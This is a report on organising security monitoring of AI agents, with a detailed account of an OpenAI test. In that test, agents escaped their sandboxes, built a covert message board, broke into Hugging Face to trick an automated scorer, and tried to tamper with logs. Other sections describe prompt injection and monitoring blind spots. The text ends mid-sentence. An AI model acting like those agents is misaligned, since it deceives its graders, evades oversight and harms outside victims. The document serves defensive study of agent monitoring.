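# Where to place an AI security operations centre in relation to the enterprise SOC

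## What does an AI security operations centre watch?

A security operations centre, or SOC, is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and accounts for signs of attack and starts the response. Most large organisations have one, and many now also run AI agents. An agent is an AI model that uses tools and works through many steps with little human direction to complete a task, such as repairing software, answering support tickets or arranging purchases. Agents sometimes do harm, and an AI security operations centre, or AI SOC, is a team that detects the harm, finds out what happened and stops it. An organisation can give this work to its existing SOC (the enterprise SOC), put a specialist team beside it, or set up a separate team with its own manager and authority. The right choice depends a good deal on how similar watching agents is to watching computers.

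Security vendors mostly use the name "AI SOC" for something else. Darktrace, which sells security software, defines it as a SOC that uses artificial intelligence to detect, investigate and respond to threats. "AI-assisted SOC" is a clearer name for this, because the SOC's job is the same and only the tools are new. The market has not settled on a name. According to Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained*, the research firm Gartner named the category "AI SOC Agents" in October 2025, and six firms now cover it under five labels. Vectra AI also cites a 2026 survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners in which 57% of the teams using AI in their SOC had a person review every verdict.

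IBM's *From SOC to AI-SOC* uses nearly the same label for a different job, protecting AI systems themselves. IBM is mainly concerned with attackers who poison training data, copy models or skew their outputs, in systems such as fraud detection and credit scoring. The team discussed in this report instead watches AI agents for misbehaviour, whatever the cause. It could in principle do this without using any AI, so it is also distinct from an AI-assisted SOC, which might not watch any agents.

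### One alert in an enterprise SOC

*11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the American non-profit research company MITRE, describes the SOC as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. MITRE advises giving the SOC a written charter signed by executives so that other departments cooperate. The SOC works from telemetry, the records that machines, networks and identity systems produce about activity on them.

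Most of that activity is harmless. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guidance *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines an event as any observable occurrence, such as a login or a software update. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence. An incident is an occurrence that endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks the law or the organisation's security policies. A SOC's daily work is to find the few incidents among many events.

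Suppose a clerk in the accounts department types a password into a fake login page. That night someone logs in to the clerk's mailbox from a country where the company has no staff, and sets up a rule that forwards invoices to an outside address. The identity system records the login and the mail server records the forwarding rule. Both records go to the SIEM (security information and event management) system, where a SOC collects and searches telemetry. Neither is remarkable alone, since people travel and forward mail. But a correlation rule in the SIEM links them because they involve the same account within the same hour, and the SIEM raises an alert and opens a ticket.

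An analyst then triages the alert, making a first judgement of whether it is false, harmless or in need of investigation. Nelson and colleagues advise against taking cases in order of arrival. They suggest weighing how critical the asset is, what the activity has done to operations and data, how far it has got, who seems to be behind it and how easily the organisation could recover. A mailbox that handles payments ranks high. The analyst reaches the clerk, who has not left the country, and the case moves to investigation. The analyst now needs to find out which messages the intruder opened, whether the same address logged in to other accounts and whether colleagues received the same fake page. For such questions, MITRE generally rates records from laptops and servers above records of network traffic. Once the facts meet the organisation's criteria, the SOC declares an incident.

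Containment stops the harm from spreading, here by ending the intruder's session, resetting the password and deleting the forwarding rule. In recovery, the company corrects any invoice the intruder altered and returns the mailbox to use. Large incidents involve the same two steps. In July 2026 the AI developer OpenAI found that agents in a cybersecurity test had broken into its own research systems. In the first hours of July 20, according to its technical report, responders shut down six groups of containers that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 software repositories. Recovery took much more work. OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew to be compromised and began a full rebuild of the affected cluster, along with its database and storage.

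### Why agents are hard to detect

Detection in a SOC mostly looks for activity that matches known attacks or departs from what a user or machine normally does. The intruder in the clerk's mailbox stands out because the login comes from the wrong place. An agent usually runs where it should, and Earnest (2026), in *When AI agents go rogue*, notes that agents log in correctly, work through approved connections and carry out steps that look normal in isolation. Earnest markets security software for OpenText, which sells a remedy, but OpenAI's experience supports the point. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login to an internal server so that they could fetch software packages. The agents used that login to leave messages for one another, which required no software flaw and appeared in the server's records as an authorised account writing files.

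Attackers can also disguise their actions as those of a trusted agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's identity. The audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

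Sometimes permitted actions are harmful in combination. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious employee outside the IT group asks an agent that installs security patches to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both. Administrators install patches and delete old logs every week, so an analyst who looks at either action alone has little reason to worry. An agent can also depart from the purpose of its task. If told to maximise a system's uptime, it might switch off security updates because they force restarts. Only someone who knows the instruction and what its author wanted can tell that the agent has gone wrong.

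Earnest proposes learning each agent's normal behaviour and flagging deviations. That probably works for an agent with a narrow job, such as issuing refunds, but it should work less well for a general coding agent, whose tasks change by the hour. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that identical prompts can lead to different actions, and that agents may start sub-agents or pass work down long chains that operators cannot always see.

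IBM observes that companies nearly always treat odd model behaviour as an engineering problem. Data scientists retune the model, and nobody asks whether an attacker is involved. The formal definition of an incident does not settle who should get the case. An agent that strays from its task while staying within its permissions has not clearly acted "without lawful authority", and it can have broken a security policy only if someone wrote one on what agents may do.

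Ordinary security tools can detect some agent misbehaviour. OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring caught its agents in June 2026, when they ran a port sweep (a systematic probe of machines for open network services), and again in July, when they made unusual calls to identity systems. Alarms built for intruders go off when an agent behaves like one, but they can miss agents that do damage without looking like intruders, as well as what an agent does before it starts to look like one.

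### What telemetry and transcripts can show

Besides telemetry, agents leave transcripts, which contain their instructions, written reasoning, tool calls and the results of those calls. If telemetry shows an analyst that a program running under a particular account opened a file at 14:02, the transcript can add the request that led the agent to open it and the reason the agent gave.

The OpenAI case shows how much this second record can add. Responders knew from the port sweep that something in the research environment was probing the network, and they traced it to a test. Later reviews of the agents' reasoning revealed details that no network log would have contained. The agents' motive was to find the test's answers online instead of solving its problems, and some also tried to fool the automated graders and wrote openly about the deception.

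Transcripts are long, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that much of their content can be repetitive or useless for oversight. Reading them well takes time. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes work at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days to form an independent view of this one incident. A transcript can also be incomplete. If an agent starts a script, the transcript will include the command and any output it returned, but perhaps not every connection the script made.

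An analyst also cannot take the agent's reasoning on trust. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that some AI systems have misrepresented their own actions. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs, although none of the attempts it observed changed the records that its monitors see. An analyst therefore needs telemetry to check what an agent did, even with a complete transcript.

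### Three causes behind the same alert

After confirming that an agent did something harmful, an analyst still has to find out why. An outsider may have manipulated it. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a phishing email that causes an email-handling agent to download malware. An outsider may also have poisoned the training data or planted a backdoor in the model.

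The organisation may also have configured the agent badly. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. People also remove safeguards on purpose. Coding agents normally ask before they run commands or edit files, and *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass*, a detection rule from the security software company Elastic, checks for agents started with those prompts switched off.

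The remaining cause is misalignment, where a model acts against what its developer or user intended. This can happen without an attacker. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) treats uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives as a security risk separate from attacks and backdoors.

Real cases can involve both a faulty set-up and bad behaviour by the model. In May 2026 OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files in an environment with no internet access. The agent tried to break into the package server to get a way out.

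The right fix depends on the cause. If an outsider is responsible, a SOC can follow its usual practice of tracing the source, blocking it and looking for other victims. If the cause is a bad configuration, the settings need to change. If the model is misaligned, there is no intruder to remove and a new password does not change the model, which may behave the same way everywhere else the organisation runs it. SOC tools do not always prompt analysts to consider misalignment. For example, a rule from Elastic (2026) picks out security alerts that involve AI coding assistants, and its description mentions prompt injection, malicious add-on skills and supply-chain abuse, all of which come from outside. An analyst who relied on that description would look for an attacker when there might not be one.

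### An agent opens a password store

Suppose a developer gives a coding agent on a Mac the routine task of fixing a failing test of the company's login page. While working on it, the agent opens the file where Firefox stores encrypted passwords and the file that holds the key to decrypt them.

Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* is a rule for this situation. It checks the program's name against a list of known AI tools and the file's name against a list of sensitive files. It runs every five minutes over the previous nine minutes of records and rates a match as high severity. Elastic wrote the rule in December 2025 and last revised it in September 2026. On Linux it would miss this case, because Elastic's records there cover file creation but not yet file opening. As written, it would also miss the case if the agent had run a separate command to read the files, because the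 telemetry would carry that command's name instead of the agent's.

The alert fires on the Mac. Under Elastic's instructions, the analyst checks whether the company has authorised the tool, whether the activity is usual for this user, whether the agent went through several sensitive folders in a row, and whether the same machine shows signs of data leaving. The activity may be innocent, since security scanners and code analysis sometimes touch such files. With telemetry alone, the analyst can identify the machine, the account, the files and the time, and can look for a suspicious connection afterwards. The telemetry doesn't include the developer's request or anything the agent read or wrote before it opened the files.

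The transcript fills that gap. Here are three versions of it that could lie behind much the same telemetry.

| Cause | What the agent did just before opening the files | What needs fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Outside manipulation | It read a help page on which an attacker had hidden an instruction to collect saved passwords | Access to the page, and any other agent that has read it |
| Faulty configuration | It followed a project setting to search the whole home folder for anything about logins | The setting, and the agent's access to files |
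| Misalignment | It found the test account locked, and wrote that the developer's own password would get it past the page | The model's conduct, wherever else it might meet a locked account |

The transcript will not show whether the passwords were sent anywhere. If the agent passed them to a script that contacted an outside server, the evidence is in the network telemetry. Elastic advises changing any credentials the tool may have exposed, which is sensible in all three versions, even before anyone knows the cause. The transcript also needs careful handling, because it contains a copy of any password the agent printed while it worked.

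## Which arrangements are possible, and which do companies use?

The analyst who gets the alert about the developer's Mac needs both the network telemetry and the agent's transcript, and different departments may hold them. The company has to decide which team employs that analyst, which records the analyst can open and what they may switch off.

There are three broad arrangements. In an integrated arrangement, the enterprise SOC also monitors AI agents, with one alert queue, one manager and one set of procedures. In a co-located arrangement, two specialist teams keep their own staff but share a workplace or chat channel, a case system and an incident procedure. In a separate arrangement, the AI SOC has its own staff, tools, manager and authority, and hands cases to the enterprise SOC when needed.

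| Feature | Integrated | Co-located | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | The SOC manager, under the head of security | A manager for each team, often under the same executive | Its own manager, often outside the security department |
| Staff | The SOC's analysts, with extra training or a few AI specialists among them | Two groups of specialists who work cases together | Its own analysts and its own on-call rota |
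| Tools | One SIEM and one alert queue | Different detection tools, one case system | Its own detection tools and case system |
| Access to data | SOC analysts can open telemetry and transcripts | Each team opens its own records and shares them within a case | Transcripts stay with the AI SOC, which passes on extracts |
| Authority to act | The SOC's incident lead decides | Each team acts on its own systems, under one agreed lead | The AI SOC pauses agents itself and asks the SOC to isolate machines |

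These are typical combinations, but a company can mix them because each feature can change independently. For example, an AI SOC might report to the head of security but not share its transcripts. Crowley (2026) notes in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* that some organisations already separate tools from staffing elsewhere in security, monitoring their industrial equipment with entirely separate systems but the same team. A company that announces an "AI SOC" could therefore mean any of several arrangements.

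Under integration, the alert from the Mac goes into the general queue. The analyst on shift checks the telemetry, reads the transcript and changes the exposed passwords under the SOC's usual procedure. No handover can go wrong, but the case depends on one analyst, who may have spent the morning on phishing emails and now has to tell a planted instruction from a careless project setting.

With co-location, that analyst adds an AI specialist to the case. The analyst checks whether the passwords left the machine while the specialist works out why the agent opened the files. This occupies two people, who need a rule on which of them leads. With separation, the alert still reaches the enterprise SOC first, because Elastic's rule runs on the SOC's telemetry. The SOC has to notice that an agent is involved and pass the case on, and the AI SOC then has to ask the enterprise SOC about network traffic.

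### Who the team reports to

A manager's other duties probably affect which alerts get attention. There is little direct evidence of this, but each manager's incentives are fairly easy to guess from their responsibilities.

The head of security, usually called the chief information security officer (CISO), is accountable for breaches and so has good reason to contain a suspicious agent quickly. The CISO also controls many of the accounts and machines involved. The weak point is harm that doesn't involve a breach, such as an agent ruining a few hundred customer orders while staying within its permissions. A busy security department may decide that another department should handle it.

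IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) argues that AI governance belongs with the CISO, because security leaders combine technical depth with experience of managing risk across departments. IANS sells research and advice to security leaders, whose role would grow under this proposal. The paper also concedes that bias, regulation and transparency extend beyond the usual scope of security. Deloitte, which sells consulting, describes the CISO as having to work with other executives on decisions that belong to them, and recommends named owners and clear decision rights.

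The head of AI, or whoever runs the platform the agents work on, knows what the agents are for and can change a bad setting within minutes. But this manager gets credit for having agents in use, so each paused agent counts against them. IBM's complaint that companies treat odd model behaviour as an engineering problem would probably apply most strongly to this arrangement.

Reporting to safety or research leadership is mainly an option for AI developers. These leaders want to know why a model misbehaved, which helps when the cause is misalignment. But a researcher may want to let a strange run continue because it is informative. A company that rents its models usually can't retrain them, so it has less use for this reporting line.

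A company could place its AI SOC in a risk function, which is independent of both the people who deploy agents and the people who defend the network. GRC Outlook's *The AI SOC's Hardest Year* expects the CISO, the platform owner and a model-risk function to share ownership of the agents that SOCs themselves use. Banks have model-risk functions to check their credit and trading models. These functions mostly work by periodic review, so the company would have to build a team to answer alerts at night.

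IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search surveyed 113 CISOs in April and May 2026. According to Security Today (2026), 74% of the optimistic CISOs reported clearly defined ownership of AI governance, compared with 40% of the pessimists, and 81% of the optimists owned the AI security budget, compared with half of the pessimists. Clear ownership may make AI safer to use, but the survey is weak evidence for this because optimism is a poor measure of security and well-run companies may have both clear ownership and optimistic CISOs.

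### The case for integration

The most authoritative support for integration comes from the six government agencies behind the Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance, which have no product to sell. They advise organisations to handle AI security within their established cyber security frameworks, not as a standalone discipline. They reason that AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks and face many of the same threats, and that AI risk becomes harder to separate from other risk as companies put AI into more of their systems.

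This is advice about frameworks, meaning principles such as least privilege, continuous monitoring and incident response. A company could follow all of it with two teams. The advice counts against an AI SOC that invents its own definition of an incident and its own rules for handling one. The agencies also admit that controls designed for people do not always work for agents, so they aren't claiming that an existing SOC is ready.

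Daniel Card, a security consultant quoted in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, puts the argument more bluntly. He says agents are computer programs that can write code as they go, and defenders can observe, detect and block whatever a program does. That is broadly true of an agent's actions, but it helps less with harmful actions that the agent had permission to take.

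Sayers' *AI Security Operations* (2026) argues most strongly against separate teams. Sayers, an IT consultancy, recommends placing AI experts in existing departments and handling AI alerts through the same triage, escalation and documentation as other alerts. Otherwise, it argues, the SOC has blind spots, and two response processes run in parallel without clear accountability. Sayers also says that without a plan, security staff can notice something odd but have no authority over the application, engineers can understand the model but miss the security risk, and lawyers can hear about the incident only after it has affected outsiders. This is plausible, but Sayers gives no example of a company where it happened, and it sells the integration work it recommends.

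IBM, which also sells SOC products and services, reaches the same conclusion. It describes the AI SOC as a capability added to the existing SOC without creating a new department. Analysts learn to recognise attacks on AI, platform teams supply the telemetry, and data scientists join the incident response. The SOC's automated procedures gain new steps, such as slowing a model's responses or rolling the model back to an earlier version.

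IBM's article also explains well why integration can fail. It says that ordinary SOCs lack the telemetry to distinguish an attack on a model from normal drift, and the authority to intervene in the systems that train and run models. If a company made its SOC responsible for monitoring agents without providing both, the SOC couldn't do the job.

Zoldjalali (2026), in *How to Secure AI and Find the Gaps in Your Security Operations*, argues that speed also matters, because the damage may grow while an investigator establishes what happened, who did it, why, how and where else it could happen. Zoldjalali works for Darktrace, which sells a platform for joining up such evidence, but one of the article's tests is useful whatever a company buys. An analyst picks any alert and has one hour to write the full sequence of events. If more than half of the hour goes on combining exports from different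 tools, the tools are poorly connected. A company considering a separate AI SOC could run this test across both teams.

Some evidence also suggests that SOCs already have too many disconnected tools. SANS, a security training organisation, surveyed 69 senior security leaders alongside its main SOC survey. Crowley reports that 24% of them named a lack of enterprise-wide visibility as the biggest barrier to using their SOC fully, the most common answer. Practitioners complained of alerts that nobody had correlated and tools that did not work together. A second team with its own screens could easily make these problems worse.

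### The case for a separate team

Fewer people argue publicly for a separate team, at least for companies that use agents without building models. Microsoft's *Accelerate AI Transformation with Strong Security* comes closest, urging companies to form a dedicated AI security team with members from several functions. Microsoft says such a team ensures rigorous testing, quick discovery of vulnerabilities and up-to-date security protocols. Those are mostly jobs for office hours, and they don't settle who handles alerts overnight. Microsoft also sells security products, though its advice on teams doesn't obviously favour them.

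Microsoft understates the argument from expertise. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* describes how specialists judge agents. Jared Phipps of JetStream Security, which sells software for governing agents, gives the example of a flight-scheduling agent that tries to order computers. Ordering computers is normal for a company, and it is suspicious here only because the agent's job is to schedule flights. Patrick Oathout leads safety testing at Scale AI, where testers begin each project by listing around 15 kinds of harm, with examples of safe, bad and borderline output for each. They also check an agent's written reasoning for early warning signs, such as acknowledging a rule and then finding a loophole. SOC analysts can learn these skills, but they get little practice in them in their normal work.

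Phipps adds that a rogue agent is more often stuck in a loop, using up its computing budget, than carrying out a major cyberattack. If that is right, many agent alerts would be of little interest to a SOC, which might learn to ignore them. Phipps also wants to be able to stop and restart one agent while the rest of the system keeps running, comparing the alternative to closing a whole factory because one machine broke. This is easier for someone who knows how the agents depend on each other.

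Confidentiality is another reason to separate the two centres, but a short list of authorised readers, who could work in any department, could also address it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that agent systems collect so many prompts, company documents and access keys that they become attractive targets. Sending every transcript to the SIEM would let far more people read this material unless the SOC restricted access, as it presumably does already for investigations of staff. AI developers have more at stake because they have unreleased models to protect.

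The arrangements also differ in whom the team is independent of. An AI SOC under the head of AI is independent of the security department but not of the people who deploy the agents. One under the CISO has the opposite problem, because SOCs increasingly run their own agents, and a SOC that monitors every agent in the company also monitors those. In a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, half reported security or monitoring agents in production, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*.

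The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs, and preventing agents from writing to logs. Either measure can work within a single team. Independent records would expose an agent that lies about its actions, but dealing with a manager who doesn't want to hear about a problem depends on the reporting line.

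Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, argues in ITPro that a dashboard and a SIEM full of logs do not amount to visibility. OpenAI's security monitoring did catch its agents twice, so his claim that OpenAI had all the logs and still caught nothing is too strong. But he proposes a fair test: if a developer gave a coding agent a long task and walked away, would anyone notice that it had started to attack another company? An organisation can fail that test with any of the three arrangements.

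### The case for co-location

Co-location is meant to keep the specialists and avoid the gaps. It addresses Sayers's objection about parallel processes because both teams use the same incident procedure and case record. The AI specialists can also keep most transcripts to themselves and share only the relevant ones.

Few supporters of this arrangement use its name. Microsoft's dedicated team fits the description fairly well, because Microsoft's survey found that such teams mostly report to security executives. Zoldjalali applies the same idea to tools, advising companies to strengthen their general security operations and introduce dedicated protections for agents together.

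The drawback is the cost of two groups of staff, and a small company may have only one person who understands its agents. A cheaper option is for people from outside the SOC to move into response roles when an incident needs them, as happens in some organisations Crowley describes. An engineer who looks after agents could do this for agent incidents, provided that the SOC recognises these incidents and can reach the engineer.

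Shared channels can also leave an alert unhandled, because two teams that both see it may each assume that the other has it. This can't happen to a team working alone, so co-location needs a firmer rule about who leads than either alternative does.

### Who owns agent security in practice

Several organisations asked about ownership in 2026, but they worded the question differently and got different results. Besides the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey, the security company Check Point published one by the research group Cybersecurity Insiders, as TechInformed reported. ISACA (2026), a professional association that sells AI training and credentials, polled audit, governance, security and privacy professionals. Splunk, which makes a widely used SIEM, surveyed CISOs, and Turner reports the findings in *Only 6% of CISOs Have Deployed Agentic AI in Security Operations*.

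| Reported by | Who answered | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security | 228 IT and security professionals | Responsibility when an agent takes an unintended or undesired action | Security or IT 28%, development or engineering 25%, business or product owners 18%, unsure 15% |
| TechInformed | 1,042 cybersecurity and IT professionals | Primary accountability for AI security risk | CISO or security team 44%, cross-functional committee 40%, chief information officer or IT 36% |
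| ISACA | More than 3,400 audit, governance, security and privacy professionals | Ultimate responsibility if an AI system causes harm or serious error | Board or executives 28%, chief information or technology officer 18%, CISO 13%, don't know 20% |
| Turner | 650 CISOs | Responsibility for AI governance and risk management | Nearly all CISOs said they had it |

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because a board can be ultimately responsible for harm while the CISO is accountable for security and an engineer has to repair the agent. Check Point's figures add up to 120%, so some respondents must have named more than one owner. The respondents' own jobs probably affected their answers too, since CISOs were much surer of their responsibility than ISACA's broader group was.

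The Cloud Security Alliance's question is the most relevant here because it is about agents and a particular bad event. No department reached 30%. If an agent misbehaves without an attacker being involved, it seems that many companies would first have to work out which department is responsible.

Committees are common. Besides the 40% in Check Point's survey, IANS reports that half of organisations have a dedicated AI governance committee. A committee can write the policy on what agents may do, but it can't triage alerts.

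None of these surveys directly measures whether the people who watch AI agents work inside the enterprise SOC, beside it or apart from it. The main SOC survey from SANS (2026), published in June, had 444 qualified responses. Its list of about 20 SOC activities, from alert triage to penetration testing, does not include watching AI agents.

Surveys about dedicated AI security teams are the next best evidence, and their results differ widely. BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (July 2025) reported that 10% of companies had such a team, and that traditional IT or security teams usually did the job elsewhere. SandboxAQ, which has a cybersecurity business, surveyed just over 100 senior security leaders in the US and EU to produce the figure. Microsoft found that 45% had a dedicated team for generative AI security and another 35% planned one. Over six in ten said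 the team reports, or will report, to a security decision-maker.

Chance can't explain the gap, because a figure of 10% from 100 randomly chosen respondents might be wrong by only about six percentage points either way. Differences in who answered may explain part of it, and so may differences in how they understood the word "dedicated". Microsoft recommends teams drawn from several functions, and some respondents may have counted a working group whose members all have other jobs. Neither figure shows how many of these teams handle alerts.

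Together, the surveys suggest that most companies leave AI security with their existing security or IT departments, and that where a special team exists, it usually belongs to the security side. Spending plans follow a similar pattern. TechInformed reports that in a survey by Check Point, itself a platform vendor, 37% said their main investment over the next year would be consolidation around existing platform vendors, compared with 20% for specialised AI security tools.

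### How much companies watch

A security team can be formally responsible for agent security without monitoring the agents. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), sponsored by the security company Backslash, reports on a survey of 536 IT and security professionals. Of their security teams, 76% had a role in governing the company's AI, up from 68% a year earlier. As for the work involved, 30% named security assessments and penetration tests, 26% helping other teams deploy AI securely, 19% writing policy and 16% monitoring for breaches. These figures add up to 91%, so respondents probably chose one main activity, and some who chose another may also do a little monitoring. Still, most of the effort seems to go into one-off checks.

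Other surveys found similar gaps. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) reports that 31% of the 113 CISOs in its survey with Artico Search used prompt logging and monitoring. The share of companies that keep and read whole transcripts could well be lower, since prompts are only the start of a transcript. In the same survey, 60% kept a register of approved AI tools, but only 21% had a dedicated inventory of non-human identities, the accounts that agents and other software use. Okta, which sells identity software, surveyed more than 300 security executives for *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) and found that fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were and what they could do.

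Some companies that keep records review them only after an agent has acted, which can explain a deleted database but not prevent the deletion. In the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey, 39% reported using logging and monitoring only after the event to control high-impact or sensitive agent actions, and 32% had checks that run while the agent works, according to Help Net Security.

No good figure exists for the share of agents that anyone monitors, and the closest one measures ownership. In late 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance collected 445 responses for a different survey, and 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 16% also reported high confidence in detecting threats specific to agents. Zenity, which sells security for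 agents, paid for this survey and helped write the questions, so it had an interest in alarming answers. Another vendor, the monitoring company WanAware, found that nine in ten IT leaders thought they could root out rogue agents, though only 26% thought they could measure the impact within minutes, according to IT Brew. People may well be more confident about finding a rogue agent eventually than about detecting it in time.

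Authority to act is also unclear. In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. ISACA later reported that only 12% said their organisation had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting AI systems down.

A typical company today probably has an integrated arrangement by default, because the existing security team was given the job without anyone comparing the options. Many such teams lack the transcripts or a list of agents. These surveys are therefore poor evidence of whether integration works, since most of the companies in them have hardly tried it.

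### When an outside firm runs the SOC

Many companies hire an outside firm to do some of their monitoring. Crowley lists round-the-clock monitoring among the functions organisations most often outsource, along with penetration testing, digital forensics and threat intelligence. The outside firm often covers nights and weekends, or does the first triage and passes serious cases to the client's staff.

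This works reasonably well for a stolen mailbox, because a login from the wrong country looks much the same at every client. Analysts need local knowledge to assess agent alerts. With the developer's Mac, an outside analyst may not know whether the company has authorised the tool or what is normal for this user. The provider receives the telemetry its contract covers, and sees transcripts only if the client has arranged to send them.

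The provider may not know that an agent was involved. In the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey, 43% of organisations gave agents a shared or generic service account and 31% let them work under a human user's identity, according to Help Net Security. Most could not clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. If an agent read saved passwords at night, the provider could mistake it for a developer and might call the developer to ask about it.

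For a company with an outsourced SOC, integration means handing agent monitoring to the provider. The company would have to supply the transcripts, a current list of agents and their purposes, and the name of someone who can answer questions about them. That gives outsiders the confidential material described above, which some companies' contracts with their own customers may forbid. The company could instead keep transcripts in-house and have the provider pass on any alert that seems to involve an agent. This protects the data, but if the only person who can read a transcript works office hours, a case that starts on Friday night may wait until Monday.

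None of the surveys above shows how many providers see transcripts. Crowley advises organisations to review their outsourcing if they have not done so in the past two years, because the threats they had in mind when they signed have changed. Many of those contracts probably also predate the organisations' first agents.

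## What did the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident show about divided monitoring?

The best-documented case of how a security team copes when AI agents do serious harm is an OpenAI cybersecurity test. The agents in the test broke into OpenAI's own research systems and, in July 2026, into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. People at OpenAI had noticed agents misbehaving in late May. In June they let the test continue after an alert, and in July they repaired a damaged server and restarted the test.

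OpenAI's technical report gives the times of many events to the minute, in UTC, but it is the company's account of its own failures. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate the key findings. Wijk and colleagues, of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, investigated independently but did not check the organisational causes, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, call the limits of the investigation "terrifying".

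### The test

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a software flaw and bring back a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI uses ExploitGym to find out what a model could do in an attacker's hands, so it switches off some of the safeguards that its customers' models have.

The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, but the internal server that supplied their software packages was connected to the internet. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Two models took part in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The research model did most of the damage.

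The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that could not solve a problem rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for a way out of the sandbox.

### Warnings in May and June

The trouble started during training, before this test. On May 12 an agent left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload a missing file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. By May 26 agents had also found a way to make the server fetch things from the internet for them.

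Around then, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The technical report does not name the team or describe what it did next.

A month later, on the evening of June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights on the package server. Within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts for themselves. The next day OpenAI's security tool raised its alert about a port sweep. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and understood that agents were using the package server as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

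The agents kept using the server for another week, and from June 29 they ran their own commands on it. OpenAI doesn't report that anyone checked the server's account list on June 27. A check would have shown the two new administrator accounts.

### The repair in July

Late on July 4 the agents' traffic overloaded the package server and it stopped working. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on July 5, and at 19:50 responders opened a security incident. This time they found the administrator-level compromise, including an unauthorised permanent account and add-on programs that could run commands. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By early July 6 they had a rebuilt server running with the known flaw blocked. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software.

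The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the response did not know at the time that the board existed and did not see the significance of the agents' communication. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

The team closed the hole, changed the credentials and warned the vendor, which would have been a respectable response to an attack by an outsider. But the same models went back to work, and they still tended to look for holes. At 12:06 a.m. on July 8, at most about a day after the restart, an agent reached the internet again. That afternoon, agents set up a new message board on the rebuilt server. The research model had trained during the weeks when its predecessors' board and internet route were open, so it had probably learned to look for both.

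### The attack on Hugging Face

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the new message board. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. A few acted as coordinators, and one of them handed out hundreds of assignments.

On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face logins exposed in a public dataset and shared them on the board. At 16:07 on July 11 an agent ran the first confirmed command on one of Hugging Face's servers. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level control in several groups of servers. By July 13 they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

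OpenAI's technical report describes this as a search for the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without solving it, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

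One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We’re attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." A few agents called the attack unethical and refused to join. A person or program reading these transcripts at the time could easily have recognised an attack.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It cut the agents off on July 13. On July 16 it announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the breach had affected its own data.

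### The final alert

By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. At 12:03 on July 19 the security tool raised an alert about unusual calls to identity systems, and responders began to investigate. While they worked, the agents kept going:

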